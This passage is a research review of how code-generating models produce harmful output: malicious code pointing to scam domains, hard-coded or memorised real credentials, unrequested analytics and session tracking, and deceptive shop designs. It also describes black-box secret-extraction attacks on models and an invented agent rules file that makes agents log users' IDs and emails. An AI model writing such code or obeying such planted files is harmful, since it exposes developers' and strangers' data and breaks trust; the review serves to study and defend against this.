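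Accepting a single flag probably causes some false alarms, for example when the owner of a hijacked site has since recovered it. The services also miss scams that nobody has reported yet. At least some of the new finds were real, because MetaMask's blocklist accepted 62 domains that the researchers submitted.

The rate for ordinary programming is probably much lower than 4.24%. The prompt-writing models were told to write requests that would lead a model "to this specific webpage", and every page came from a list of scams. Few developers' requests resemble a scam site so closely. The study also has no human comparison, and a developer who searched the web for the same services might well have found the same fake documentation.

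Of the 3,150 prompts for which all four models wrote malicious code, 1,991 (63%) already contained a known scam address or domain. A model can copy an address from a prompt even if the site wasn't in its training data. The paper doesn't give the share of all 265,000 prompts that contained one, so it is unclear how much of the 4.24% comes from copying.

### Later models

To test newer models, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark from the prompts that had caught all four of the original ones. They kept all 1,159 without a scam address and a random 400 of the others, and three of the researchers removed those that were not realistic coding requests. This left 1,377 prompts, about half of them related to cryptocurrency. The rest covered tasks such as online shopping, finance and collecting data from websites. Seven models from 2025 gave these results:

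| Model | Malicious, all prompts | Malicious, prompts with no scam address | Malicious, completed programs only | Requests blocked by a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 13.8% | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 20.6% | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 35.7% | 37.8% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 44.1% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.2% | 45.3% | 0.1% |
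| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 47.0% | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47.3% | 48.8% | 47.9% | 0.9% |

These rates are much higher than 4.24% because the benchmark contains only the hardest prompts, roughly 1% of the original set. According to the paper, they should not be read as rates for everyday use. They are more useful for comparing models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely because it refused so many requests. On the 637 prompts that all seven models completed, its rate was 22.3% and GPT-5's was 25.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

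For most models, the rate was slightly higher when the prompt contained no scam address, so copying from the prompt can't be the main explanation for the benchmark results. It may still have contributed to the original 4.24%.

In a November 2025 rerun of the benchmark, GPT-4o wrote malicious code for 50% of the prompts. Its original rate was 100% because the researchers had selected only prompts for which it wrote malicious code. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model since then. The selection could also explain some of the drop, because if the model's answers vary randomly, prompts chosen for bad results tend to produce better ones on a second try.

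Giving GPT-4o a web search and telling it to check each address lowered the rate from 50% to 29%. In many of the remaining cases, the search found nothing that clearly identified the site as a scam. General-purpose safety filters did much worse. The best of the three tested, Llama Guard 3, flagged 8.4% of the malicious programs. The researchers recommend comparing every address in generated code with scam blocklists before the user sees it. That would help against known scams, but it would not flag a legitimate analytics company that the developer never chose.

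### Did the models remember the addresses or guess them?

Chen and colleagues conclude that scam sites have contaminated training data on a large scale. Their best evidence comes from the prompts that contained no scam address. The seven newer models responded to these with 1,853 different malicious domains, including 1,105 that were on neither of the original blocklists. The four older models had 2,029 malicious domains in common, although they came from three different companies. The researchers think each company's web crawl picked up the same sites.

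But all four models had answered the same prompts, and some of those prompts contained the domains or something close to them. In the paper's main example, the prompt is for a script that uses a Bitcoin-mixing service whose name has the form of a web address. Most of the models put "api." in front of the name or added a path after it. The researchers kept this prompt because the resulting address differed from the one on their list.

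A model could produce that address without having seen the site. A comment in Grok's program labels it an "Assumed API base URL" and has a note to check the service's documentation. For this prompt, guessing is at least as likely an explanation as memory.

A simple control would help distinguish guessed addresses from ones reproduced from training data. Researchers could replace each service's name with an invented one and count how often models still write an address based on the name. If models did so nearly every time, the scam addresses would be weak evidence about the training data. A guessed address is no safer for the user, since the data goes to the same server.

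### Writing keys into source code

Many online services require a key, a long string that identifies the customer and often authorises payments or access to data. A program can store it in either of these ways:

```python
# Hard-coded: anyone who can read the code can use the key
client = WeatherClient(api_key="PASTE-YOUR-KEY-HERE")

# Safer: the program reads the key from its settings
client = WeatherClient(api_key=os.environ["WEATHER_API_KEY"])
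```

The key in the hard-coded version is only a placeholder, so a model that writes it hasn't leaked anything. But the developer is likely to replace the placeholder with a real key and may then publish the code. If the key opens a customer database, anyone who finds it may be able to read the customers' records.

Models have many examples of leaked credentials to learn from. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports that GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such credentials, detected at least one in 4.61% of 69.6 million public GitHub repositories. That is about twice the share of popular repositories in which getStack found an analytics tool, although the two samples are very different.

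Early versions of GitHub Copilot sometimes wrote credentials directly into code. Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot three partly written Python programs designed to test for this, and it hard-coded credentials in 11 of 22 completions for one program and 1 of 22 for each of the others. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with a newer version and found no hard-coded credentials in 47 completions.

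The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Majdinasab and colleagues had to use different detection rules because the original study's custom rules no longer worked with the newer CodeQL. GitHub had also added a system to Copilot that blocks common insecure patterns, including hard-coded credentials. If that system removed the credentials, the underlying model may still generate them. Even without these problems, finding no cases in 47 completions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

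Chatbots still hard-coded keys after that. In *LLMs are Teaching Developers to Hardcode API Keys* (Leon, 2024), Truffle Security, which makes a scanner for leaked credentials, gave popular models two short requests, one to send a message through Slack and one to charge a customer $1 through the payment company Stripe. Slack's documentation recommended keeping the key in the program's settings, while Stripe's example hard-coded it. Most models hard-coded keys, and the newest did best.

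The choice of services partly separates the influence of official documentation from that of other code. Hard-coding was common even for Slack, whose own examples were safe, so models may have learned it from the many projects that ignore Slack's advice. Two requests are only weak evidence for this. Developers also often hard-code a key in a short demonstration to keep it simple, and a model may do the same for a short request.

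Leon also gave the requests to GPT-4o through Copilot. The model wrote code with hard-coded keys in the chat window and code that read the keys from settings in the editing window. Something about the context determined which version it wrote, although neither window's hidden instructions mentioned security. In the chat window, a filter detected the problem, but the developer saw only a small note reading "1 vulnerability".

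To look for the source of this behaviour, Truffle Security scanned the December 2024 archive of Common Crawl, which holds 2.67 billion web pages (Leon, 2025, *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*). It found 11,908 different credentials that still worked, spread over 2.76 million pages, about 0.1% of the archive. One key for WalkScore, a service that rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, appeared 57,029 times.

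That article's title overstates the evidence. DeepSeek-V3 had probably finished learning from web data by July 2024, according to the unofficial estimate that Chen and colleagues cite, so this archive was too late to be in its training data. Earlier archives probably contain similar credentials, but many of the keys were in page scripts and forms, which corpus builders usually discard. In the text, Leon more carefully describes training data as one influence among several.

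In GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 3.2% of the commits (saved sets of changes) that developers made with Claude Code leaked a credential, compared with 1.5% of all public commits on GitHub, an amplification ratio of about 2.1. The leaked credentials were apparently developers' actual keys, not placeholders.

The comparison doesn't control for the kind of project. Developers who use Claude Code may build more software that depends on AI services, and leaked keys for such services rose by 81% in 2025. Their commits may also be larger, which would make each one more likely to contain a leaked key. The figure also doesn't show who added the key. A coding agent could have copied it from a settings file, or the developer could have pasted it into the code. GitGuardian itself says people should not read the gap as a simple failure of the tool.

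### Real secrets from the training data

A model that has memorised part of its training data can also output someone else's credential. This differs from hard-coding because the developer who receives the code may be in no danger, while the credential's owner does not know that a model can reproduce it.

*Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which about 8% of prompts made Copilot reveal private information, and another in which Copilot produced 2,702 hard-coded credentials and Amazon's CodeWhisperer produced 129. The credential counts are hard to interpret because a model can easily invent a string that looks like a key.

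Nie and colleagues therefore checked whether each key was real, either by trying to connect to the service or by searching for the key on GitHub. They removed the credentials from 1,200 public files, used those files to build prompts for five open code models, and recovered 1,076 real credentials. In a preliminary test, a model gave low probabilities to the first few pieces of real keys and very high probabilities to the rest. With invented keys, the probabilities often stayed low. This is what one would expect if the model were recalling the real keys and making up the others.

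Commercial models still produce private details. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* asked three GPT models and two DeepSeek models for 6,000 test cases each, covering 15 kinds of private information. These are the averages per model at each stage of checking:

| Stage | GPT models | DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases requested | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Requests the model answered | 3,642 | 4,146 |
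| Details that looked realistic to a judge model | 1,489 | 1,457 |
| Details with 1 to 100 matches on GitHub | 302 | 195 |
| Details that human reviewers confirmed | 106 | 80 |

The confirmed rate was therefore about 1.8% of requests for the GPT models and 1.3% for the DeepSeek models. Only about one in 16 realistic-looking details passed the checks, so relying on the judge model alone would have greatly overstated the number of leaks. Passwords, PINs and secret keys made up about 25 of the 106 confirmed details from the GPT models and 13 of the 80 from the DeepSeek models. Most of the others were details such as names, email addresses and account names.

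The reviewers confirmed that a detail belonged to someone, but not that the model had learned it from that person's code. A model can invent a common account name that happens to exist. The prompts also included realistic fragments to discourage placeholders. The researchers took some of these fragments from leaks they had confirmed in earlier runs, so a model could have repeated part of its prompt. Such repetition probably doesn't explain most of the leaks, because the method still found about 63 without the fragments, compared with 99 with them. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) examines the same problem in language models generally, where cues in a prompt can make a detail look memorised.

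Someone without access to a model's internal probabilities can still recover keys from it. In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on code containing 100 keys for each of five services. Using only the models' text output, they recovered an average of 35 to 49 keys per service, depending on the model, compared with 28 to 44 when they simply asked each model to complete the code.

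Those rates apply to models the researchers deliberately trained on the keys shortly before the test. In a commercial model, any one key is a tiny part of the training data. Zhao and colleagues also tested three deployed models and show six keys from them: three from a Qwen model, one from OpenAI's GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Claude Haiku 4.5. They do not report how many attempts this took, so the rate is unknown.

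All six keys had matches on GitHub. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test whether any worked. Some could be sample keys that many projects had copied from documentation, which would show memorisation but endanger no one. Still, the matches are evidence that fairly recent commercial models can reproduce specific strings from public code. They can reproduce longer passages too. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI withdrew a well-known coding benchmark after finding that leading models repeated its reference solutions almost word for word.

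### What copied secrets say about analytics code

A key made of 32 random letters and digits has 62³², or about 2 × 10⁵⁷, possible values. If a model writes a key that is also on GitHub and wasn't in the prompt, that key was almost certainly in its training data. Researchers can conclude this without access to the training corpus. A scam address is weaker evidence of training exposure unless its name is unusual and the prompt gives no hint of it.

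Analytics code rarely contains anything so distinctive, apart from the account number in a standard tag. None of these studies looked for account numbers, but researchers could extract them from generated websites and search public code for matches.

A copied tag would show that a model can reproduce tracking code, but not how often it adds any. Most of the memorisation studies used prompts that called for a key or a personal detail, but a request for a bakery website does not call for a tracker. Many models can probably write standard analytics tags from memory, because models reproduce repeated passages more readily and these tags are among the most repeated code on the web. Yet Harvv found few such tags on websites built with AI tools.

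## Does the behaviour come from the training data?

Judging from other coding habits, the behaviour comes partly from the training data. When researchers removed flawed functions from a model's training examples, the share of flawed functions in its output fell by more than half. None of the experiments described below removed trackers or analytics in this way, so the training data is a plausible but undemonstrated source of them. The prompt, the platform and the files in a project can also lead to data collection in a finished program.

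### Five possible sources

Suppose a coding agent builds a bakery website, and the finished site reports every visit to an analytics company. There are at least five possible explanations:

| Source | What happened | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised passage | The model repeated a tag from a public file | The tag has a distinctive detail, such as another shop's account number, that is in the corpus but not in the prompt |
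| Learned habit | Many similar files in the corpus load analytics, and the model wrote its own version | The inclusion rate is high for kinds of file that often have analytics in the corpus, and falls after retraining without those examples |
| Platform default | The hosting service counts visits unless someone turns this off | The generated code has no line for it, and a site that a person wrote for the same service does the same |
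| Aims in the prompt | The developer asked for a site that "brings customers back" | The rate falls when the prompt keeps the task and drops the aim |
| Supplied instructions or files | The project had a template or an instruction file that mentions analytics | The same model and prompt produce no tracking in an empty project |

These sources can combine. For example, a model that has memorised the standard Google Analytics tag may write it only when the prompt mentions marketing.

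Data collection and copying can come from platform defaults that the model leaves unchanged. Lovable's built-in analytics is one such default, and it covers visitors, page views, visit length, traffic sources and devices, according to Amplitude's *6 Best Analytics Tools for Apps Built with AI Coding (2026)*. Android's backup setting is another. The same code would collect or copy less on a platform with the opposite default.

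### How later training changes a habit

Training on preferred answers can strengthen or weaken a habit. Suppose 30% of a model's shop pages load an analytics script before this stage. The company rewards pages that score well, and usually also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If pages with the script score higher by Δ and are otherwise the same, and β is the strength of the penalty, then in the ideal case:

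new odds = old odds × exp(Δ/β)

If exp(Δ/β) is 2, the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.86, and the share of pages that load the script rises from 30% to 46%. If raters dislike the script and the factor is ½, the share falls to 18%. In both cases the model learned the script from the corpus, but its final rate no longer matches the corpus. If the model almost never wrote the script before preference training, doubling the odds still leaves them very small.

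The direct test is to give a model the same prompts before and after this stage. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), a study of insecure code, includes three before-and-after pairs, from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Granite families. Both versions in a pair share the same original training, so any difference between them must come from the later stage. The same design would work for analytics. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, says that later training faces "an uphill battle" against insecure patterns from the corpus, but this is an opinion, not a test result.

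There is some evidence that models write code that is more secure than public code in some ways and less secure in others. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns*, compared programs from nine open models with Stack Overflow answers to the same security-sensitive tasks. Every model program for storing passwords used a strong hashing method, compared with one of the six human answers (17%). But of the model programs checked for hard-coded secrets, 36% had one, and none of the human answers did. The study is small. Stack Overflow answers can also be many years old, so the models may have learned the stronger hashing methods from newer public code.

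### Counting a pattern in the corpus and in the output

A researcher with access to a model's whole training corpus could count how often each kind of file contains analytics, then have the model write files of each kind and count again. If the model learned from the corpus when to include analytics, the kinds of file that contain analytics most often in the corpus should also contain them most often in the model's output. This test requires a public corpus and a model trained on it. *Dolma* (2024) provides a three-trillion-token corpus of general text and a small model trained on it, OLMo-1B. For code, The Stack v2 and StarCoder2, a model trained on it, would be a natural choice.

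*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) did something similar for outdated library functions, using public code as a stand-in for the training data. The researchers collected 9,022 Python functions that called an outdated library function and 19,103 that called its replacement. They gave seven models the lines before each call and recorded the completions. Among completions that used either version, 25% to 37% used the outdated one, depending on the model.

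That range is close to the outdated version's 32% share of the public code, but this is weak evidence that the models copied the proportions. The prompts came from the same functions, and the models usually wrote whatever the original programmer had written, so a different mix of prompts would have given a different overall rate.

The models chose the outdated version 70% to 90% of the time when the preceding lines came from a function that used it, but only 9% to 18% of the time when they came from an up-to-date function. The models are old, so the exact rates have probably changed, but the result is what one would expect from a habit that depends on context. A habit of adding analytics could likewise depend on the kind of page the model is writing.

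*Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) traced one piece of flawed code, a simple file server that lets outsiders read files they should not see. The oldest copy the researchers found dates from 2010. The code spread to Stack Overflow and programming courses, although a commenter had pointed out the flaw by 2012, and the researchers confirmed the flaw in 1,756 GitHub projects. When they asked popular chatbots for this kind of server, 76 of 80 programs had the same flaw. When they asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 programs were still flawed.

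The paper concludes that the chatbots had learned the pattern. This is likely, but people and models could also arrive at the flawed version independently, because it is a simple way to write the server and ordinary browser tests don't reveal the problem. To rule this out, researchers would need a model that had never seen the code.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that looks for exact matches between a model's output and trillions of training tokens. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with changed variable names and found that it did poorly on passages longer than 15 tokens, because every changed name interrupts the match. Such a tool could probably find the fixed parts of a standard analytics tag, but would often miss a small analytics class that the model had written with its own names.

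### Retraining without the pattern

Retraining gives stronger evidence because the researchers change the data themselves. In the best example, *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) checked 4.4 million Python functions with written descriptions from The Stack using Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known problems. Its 686 rules covered problems such as security flaws, bad practice and hard-to-maintain code, and flagged 4.98% of the functions.

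The researchers then trained two copies of a small open model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. One copy learned from all the functions. The other learned from a cleaned set without the flagged functions or those with syntax errors. Both copies, and the original model, then wrote the same 551,641 functions from descriptions:

| Measure | Original model | Trained on all functions | Trained on cleaned functions |
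|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a flagged problem | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with a syntax error | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Problems found in total | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security problems (calculated from the published shares) | about 5,100 | about 5,000 | about 2,800 |
| Test problems solved (HumanEval) | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning the training examples cut the share of flagged functions by 63% and barely changed how many test problems the model solved. One task was to hash the ID of a vehicle listing. The model trained on all the code used MD5, an old method with known weaknesses, and the model trained on cleaned code used SHA-256.

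Security problems fell by only about 45%, compared with 69% for problems of all kinds. The remaining security problems may come from the original model, which had already been trained on two trillion tokens that the researchers could not clean. They may also come from bad examples that Semgrep missed. Improta and colleagues checked 400 of Semgrep's findings by hand and judged 97.75% correct, but that check doesn't measure how many problems Semgrep missed.

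The experiment also shows that a model can amplify a pattern it learned from its training data. Maintenance problems made up about 20% of the problems in the training functions but 65% of those in the output of the model trained on all the data. After cleaning, the number of maintenance problems fell by about 71%. A high amplification ratio for analytics would therefore not rule out the training data as the source.

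Two other experiments support the same conclusion. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, trained one model on unfiltered code and another on code without detectable vulnerabilities. The second model's code had fewer security problems, and the model did about as well on correctness. An earlier experiment by Cotroneo and colleagues, described in *Quality In, Quality Out*, added vulnerable functions to small training sets, and the models wrote more vulnerable code as the share of these functions rose.

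A similar experiment on tracking code looks feasible, since each training run by Improta and colleagues took about 48 hours on three consumer graphics cards. Researchers would have to use whole pages or small apps instead of single functions. Besides the models trained with and without tracking code, they would need a third, trained after removing the same number of similar files that contain no analytics. This control is needed because deleting every page with a tracker would also delete many online shops, which might make the model worse at writing shops in general.

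He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Generation and Training*, reviewed 114 papers on flaws in training data and generated code. They found that few studies isolate one property of the data while keeping the model and the way people use it the same. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models rely heavily on widely adopted libraries and called for research on how training data shapes these preferences.

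### Comparing checkpoints and tracing examples

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Giving each checkpoint the same neutral prompts would show when the behaviour appears. If the model gradually adds analytics more often as it trains on more web code, the corpus is the likely source. If the rate jumps only after preference training, that stage is at least partly responsible. However, timing alone can't identify which files led to the behaviour.

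Influence functions are meant to do that. They estimate how a model's prediction would change if one example had been missing from its training, without actually retraining the model. A common formula for the influence of a training example *z* on an output *z′* is:

influence(*z*, *z′*) = ∇L(*z′*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

L is the model's error on an example, and ∇L describes how that error changes as the model's parameters change. The score is high when learning from *z* would make the model better at predicting *z′*. H describes how the average error curves near the trained model's parameters. It is too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

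In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked three of these approximations against retraining. They trained small text models with and without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They then selected cases that only the model with the full data got right, because the removed sentences had mattered in those cases. For each case, they looked for the removed sentences among the ten with the highest estimated influence.

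For the pattern in sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences were the right ones. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, and an ordinary keyword search did much better. For facts, the figure was at most 35%, though many of the other sentences were still related to the answer. For example, a sentence about Paris that never mentions France could score highly for the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

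Retraining on filtered data also gave inconclusive results for facts. A model trained on Wikipedia got 20.5% of 3,221 facts right. Researchers removed every sentence they could find that named both parts of a fact, and many that named only one, but the retrained model still got 17.3% right. By analogy, a code model might still add analytics after researchers had removed every standard analytics tag, because it could learn the practice from tutorials and wrapper classes. The training data could therefore still be the source of the behaviour even if removing the tags didn't stop it. These were small text models with one training run each, so the percentages may not carry over to code.

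*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) presents a tool that traces planted malicious completions to the training examples behind them. Tracing a common practice such as analytics should be harder, because it probably has thousands of sources, each with a tiny effect. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to how well models solve coding problems, not to which practices they add.

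### Deceptive designs in shop components

*Deception at Scale*, Chen and colleagues' study of deceptive design, shows how much the aims in a prompt can matter. It covers 1,296 generated shop components, 1,080 in a first study and 216 in a second. In the first study, 603 components (55.8%) had at least one deceptive design, and 330 (30.6%) had two or more. The share with at least one ranged from 46.3% for DeepSeek-V3 to 60.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

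The kind of component made a much larger difference. All 72 banners advertising deals and 95.8% of membership sign-up forms had a deceptive design, but only 5.6% of search panels did. Many of these designs, such as a red button meant to create urgency, have little to do with privacy.

The cases that concern consent or personal data are mostly in forms:

- **Missing privacy information.** More than 66% of membership sign-up forms and 51% of account-creation forms asked for personal details without a privacy policy explaining their use.
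- **Forced registration.** There were 109 cases of forced sign-in or registration, in which a visitor had to hand over details or leave the page.
- **No way back.** Some account and membership pop-ups had no close button.

Some of these might disappear on a finished site, because the models wrote isolated components and a real shop might link to its privacy policy at the bottom of the page. The researchers identified forced registration partly from the models' explanations of when a form would appear, so the code alone may not force anyone to register.

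The second study used two of the models and six of the components to test three new prompts. One simply told the model to avoid deceptive designs, another listed what counts as deceptive, and the third gave twelve rules based on human values. These are the shares of components with a deceptive design:

| Prompt | First study, 360 components per prompt | Second study's models and components, 72 per prompt |
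|---|---|---|
| No added aims | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| Business aims | 68.3% | – |
| Usability rules | 46.7% | 56.9% |
| "Avoid deceptive designs" | – | 48.6% |
| List of deceptive practices | – | 45.8% |
| Human values | – | 38.9% |

The effect of business aims was statistically significant. The values prompt gave the lowest rate, but the differences between the five prompts in the last column could be due to chance (*p* = 0.21). The whole improvement came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 22 deceptive components out of 36 to 11, while DeepSeek-V3 had 17 with or without the values prompt.

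The values prompt also included explicit privacy rules, one to disclose what information the site collects and shares and another to ensure informed consent. It is therefore hard to tell whether the general values helped or the model just followed these specific instructions.

### What a prompt effect says about training

If adding a business aim makes a model write more deceptive or invasive code, the aim caused the increase. This doesn't show where the model learned to write such code, and it could still have learned it from its training data.

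Suppose 60% of marketing sites in the training data have analytics and 10% of hobby sites do. If a neutral prompt leads the model to write something like a marketing site 30% of the time and a hobby site otherwise, it will include analytics in 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25% of its sites. If stating a business aim in the prompt raises that 30% to 80%, the model will include analytics in 50% of its sites. The rate doubles although the training data is the same, because the prompt changes which part of the data the model draws on.

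The components written without added aims are better evidence that models produce deceptive designs by default, since more than half of them had one, although the prompt did ask for realistic shop components. Chen and colleagues suggest that attention-grabbing designs may be frequent in the training data, but they did not examine any training data. *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* (Lin, 2026) proposes auditing 600 designs generated from neutral, business, creative and deliberately manipulative prompts. Lin suspects that models inherit deceptive design from the web. The audit could measure how often each tool produces deceptive designs under each type of prompt, but testing whether models inherit them would also require access to the training data or a retrained model.

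A small prompt effect is also poor evidence that the behaviour comes from the training data. *Broken by Default* (2026) found that asking for secure code improved results by only 4 percentage points on average, and it infers that the models learned the flaws from public code. That could be right, but a model may also fail to follow an instruction because it can't produce the safer method or identify where to apply it. A large effect doesn't establish the cause either, as in the Android study, where privacy guidelines removed every problem.

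### Instructions that tell agents to add analytics

Analytics companies now write instructions for coding agents, so an agent can add tracking even if it has no tendency to do so unprompted. Amplitude, one such company, offers a setup prompt that developers copy into Cursor, Claude Code or another agent. The agent fetches instructions for the project's framework and adds code to record one event that the developer chooses. It also turns on default event tracking and, where the framework supports it, session replay. It then checks that data is arriving, and the developer reviews the changes before saving them to the project.

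The developer asked for analytics here, so the event they chose is not excess collection. It is less clear whether session replay is, because someone who wanted to count sign-ups may not have considered it. The review step lets them remove it if they notice it. Amplitude's article doesn't mention asking visitors for consent.

Microsoft offers a shorter route for Clarity, its free tool for session recordings and heatmaps (pictures of where visitors click and scroll). Its article *Why Vibe Coders Should Integrate Microsoft Clarity Into Their Projects* tells users of Lovable, Bolt, v0 and Replit to type "add Microsoft Clarity with project ID" followed by their own ID, and the builder then inserts the tracking script. This article doesn't mention consent either.

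Amplitude says that Cursor, Claude Code, Bolt and v0 do not generate an analytics layer themselves. It has a commercial reason to say so, but the claim agrees with the low tracker counts that Harvv found on AI-built websites. If Amplitude is right, many of the trackers in finished apps may come from setup prompts like these, or from developers who pasted in a tag.

Instructions can also reach an agent through the project itself. Many agents read a file of standing rules before they start work. Here is an invented example:

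```text
Every new page must call track("page_view").
Include the signed-in user's ID and email address.
```

A developer who asks this agent for a page of opening hours will get a page that reports who visited it, even though the request doesn't mention tracking. The developer may never have read the file. In a study that recorded only the request and the result, the tracking would look like a tendency of the model.

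It is less certain how much a model picks up from ordinary code in a project. The outdated-function study found a very strong effect, but in *SoK* (2025), models reproduced vulnerabilities about as often whether they were shown vulnerable or corrected versions of 200 functions. The results may differ because the outdated-function prompts stopped in the middle of a function, where the surrounding lines often determine what comes next. An agent may therefore be more likely to add an analytics call when extending a page that already has them than when starting a new page in the same project.

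Setup prompts could eventually affect training data too. If developers publish projects built from these prompts, later models will learn from code in which analytics and session replay are already turned on. The code usually will not show that someone asked for them.

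## Do developers notice such code, and do they accept it?

No one appears to have published an experiment that measures how often developers accept a tracker, permission or extra data field that a code model suggests. Indirect evidence from research on generated code in general, deceptive designs, and privacy and security mistakes suggests that many developers would keep unrequested data collection as long as the program worked, often because they had not noticed it.

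The missing experiment looks feasible. Researchers could give developers a generated weather app that sends a device ID with every forecast request, ask them to get it ready for release, and count how many remove the ID. They should then ask the developers who left it in whether they had seen it, to distinguish those who knowingly kept the ID from those who never read the line.

### What an acceptance rate counts

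What it means to accept generated code depends on how the developer receives it:

| Form of generated code | What counts as acceptance | What the rate doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Line suggestion | The developer inserts it, usually with one key | Whether the developer later changed or deleted it |
| Pull request from an agent | A maintainer merges it into the project | Whether anyone read every changed line |
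| Whole app | No standard definition, but keeping the app or putting it online would be a natural one | Whether the builder looked at the code at all |

A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a project. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) counts merged requests as accepted and those that maintainers closed without merging as rejected, and leaves out those still open.

A high acceptance rate for pull requests is very weak evidence that maintainers accept trackers. Suppose maintainers merge 80 of 100 pull requests, and two of the 100 add a tracker. The rate is 80% whether they merged both trackers or neither. A single pull request can also repair a checkout page and add an analytics call, and a maintainer who wants the repair accepts both unless they notice the call and ask for its removal.

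### How often developers accept generated code

There seems to be no recent measured acceptance rate for line suggestions. The closest figure comes from a survey of 57 developers at a technology company, reported by Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*. Forty-eight said they kept assistant-generated code, and a large share of the group kept between 25% and 50% of it. These figures are the developers' estimates from memory, and they don't show why developers discarded the rest.

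The data on pull requests is much better. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed pull requests from coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 500 stars. Maintainers merged 6,774 (61%). Merge rates differ between agents, averaging 83% for OpenAI's Codex and 45% for GitHub Copilot in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026). Several of these studies use the same public dataset, AIDev, so they are not fully independent.

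A project's past decisions are a good guide to whether it will accept a change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make software faster. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. People merged 41 of Copilot's fixes and rejected 70 without commenting. The merged and rejected fixes had descriptions and changes of similar length, but the merged ones came from projects with a longer record of accepting Copilot's work. If the same holds for data collection, whether a project accepts a tracker may depend more on how much it trusts agents than on what its maintainers think of trackers.

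Maintainers seem to be stricter when a change is visibly risky. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), they merged 61.5% of agents' security-related pull requests, 17.7 percentage points below the rate for people's. For other changes, the gap was only 6.2 points. The agents' security changes also tended to be large, which may account for part of the difference. An analytics call on a page of opening hours would probably not make a reviewer as cautious.

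### Who reads the changes

Many pull requests get little visible attention from people. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found no review comments on 50.2% of agents' pull requests, compared with 37.9% of people's. The difference was smaller for the share merged without human review, which averaged 34.5% across projects for agents and 30.5% for people.

AI agents now do much of the reviewing too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same projects. About 71% of the agents' requests had a recorded review, but only AI agents took part in 58% of those reviews, so a person left a recorded review on about 30% of the agents' requests. People probably read more than that, since maintainers can read a change without commenting. About a quarter of people's comments on the agents' requests were instructions to an agent.

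However, when people do review generated code, they may examine it at least as closely as human-written code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than people's did. A few long discussions can raise an average even if half the requests have no comments, and some of the comments may come from other agents. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

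Even a careful reviewer may not see where data goes. A pull request shows the changed lines, and a new call to `track("page_view")` looks harmless if the code that sends the event to another company is in a different file. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The method misses many such references, and reviewers can look at other files without mentioning them. The study found no robust difference between agents' and people's pull requests, so this limitation seems to apply to code review in general.

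### Shop pages made with ChatGPT

The most relevant experiment on whether people object to what a model adds is about deceptive design. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025) asked people to build pages for an invented shoe shop with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Ten participants made a product catalogue, and ten made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each then asked ChatGPT for two rounds of changes to sell more of the shop's own shoe or get more sign-ups.

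Participants had to use their own words and could not edit the code by hand. The researchers wanted neutral requests, such as "we need to get more people to buy our product". They collected 50 submissions and kept 20. They dropped those that were incomplete or appeared automated, and those in which participants dictated exact designs or used loaded language, such as asking to "force" users to sign up.

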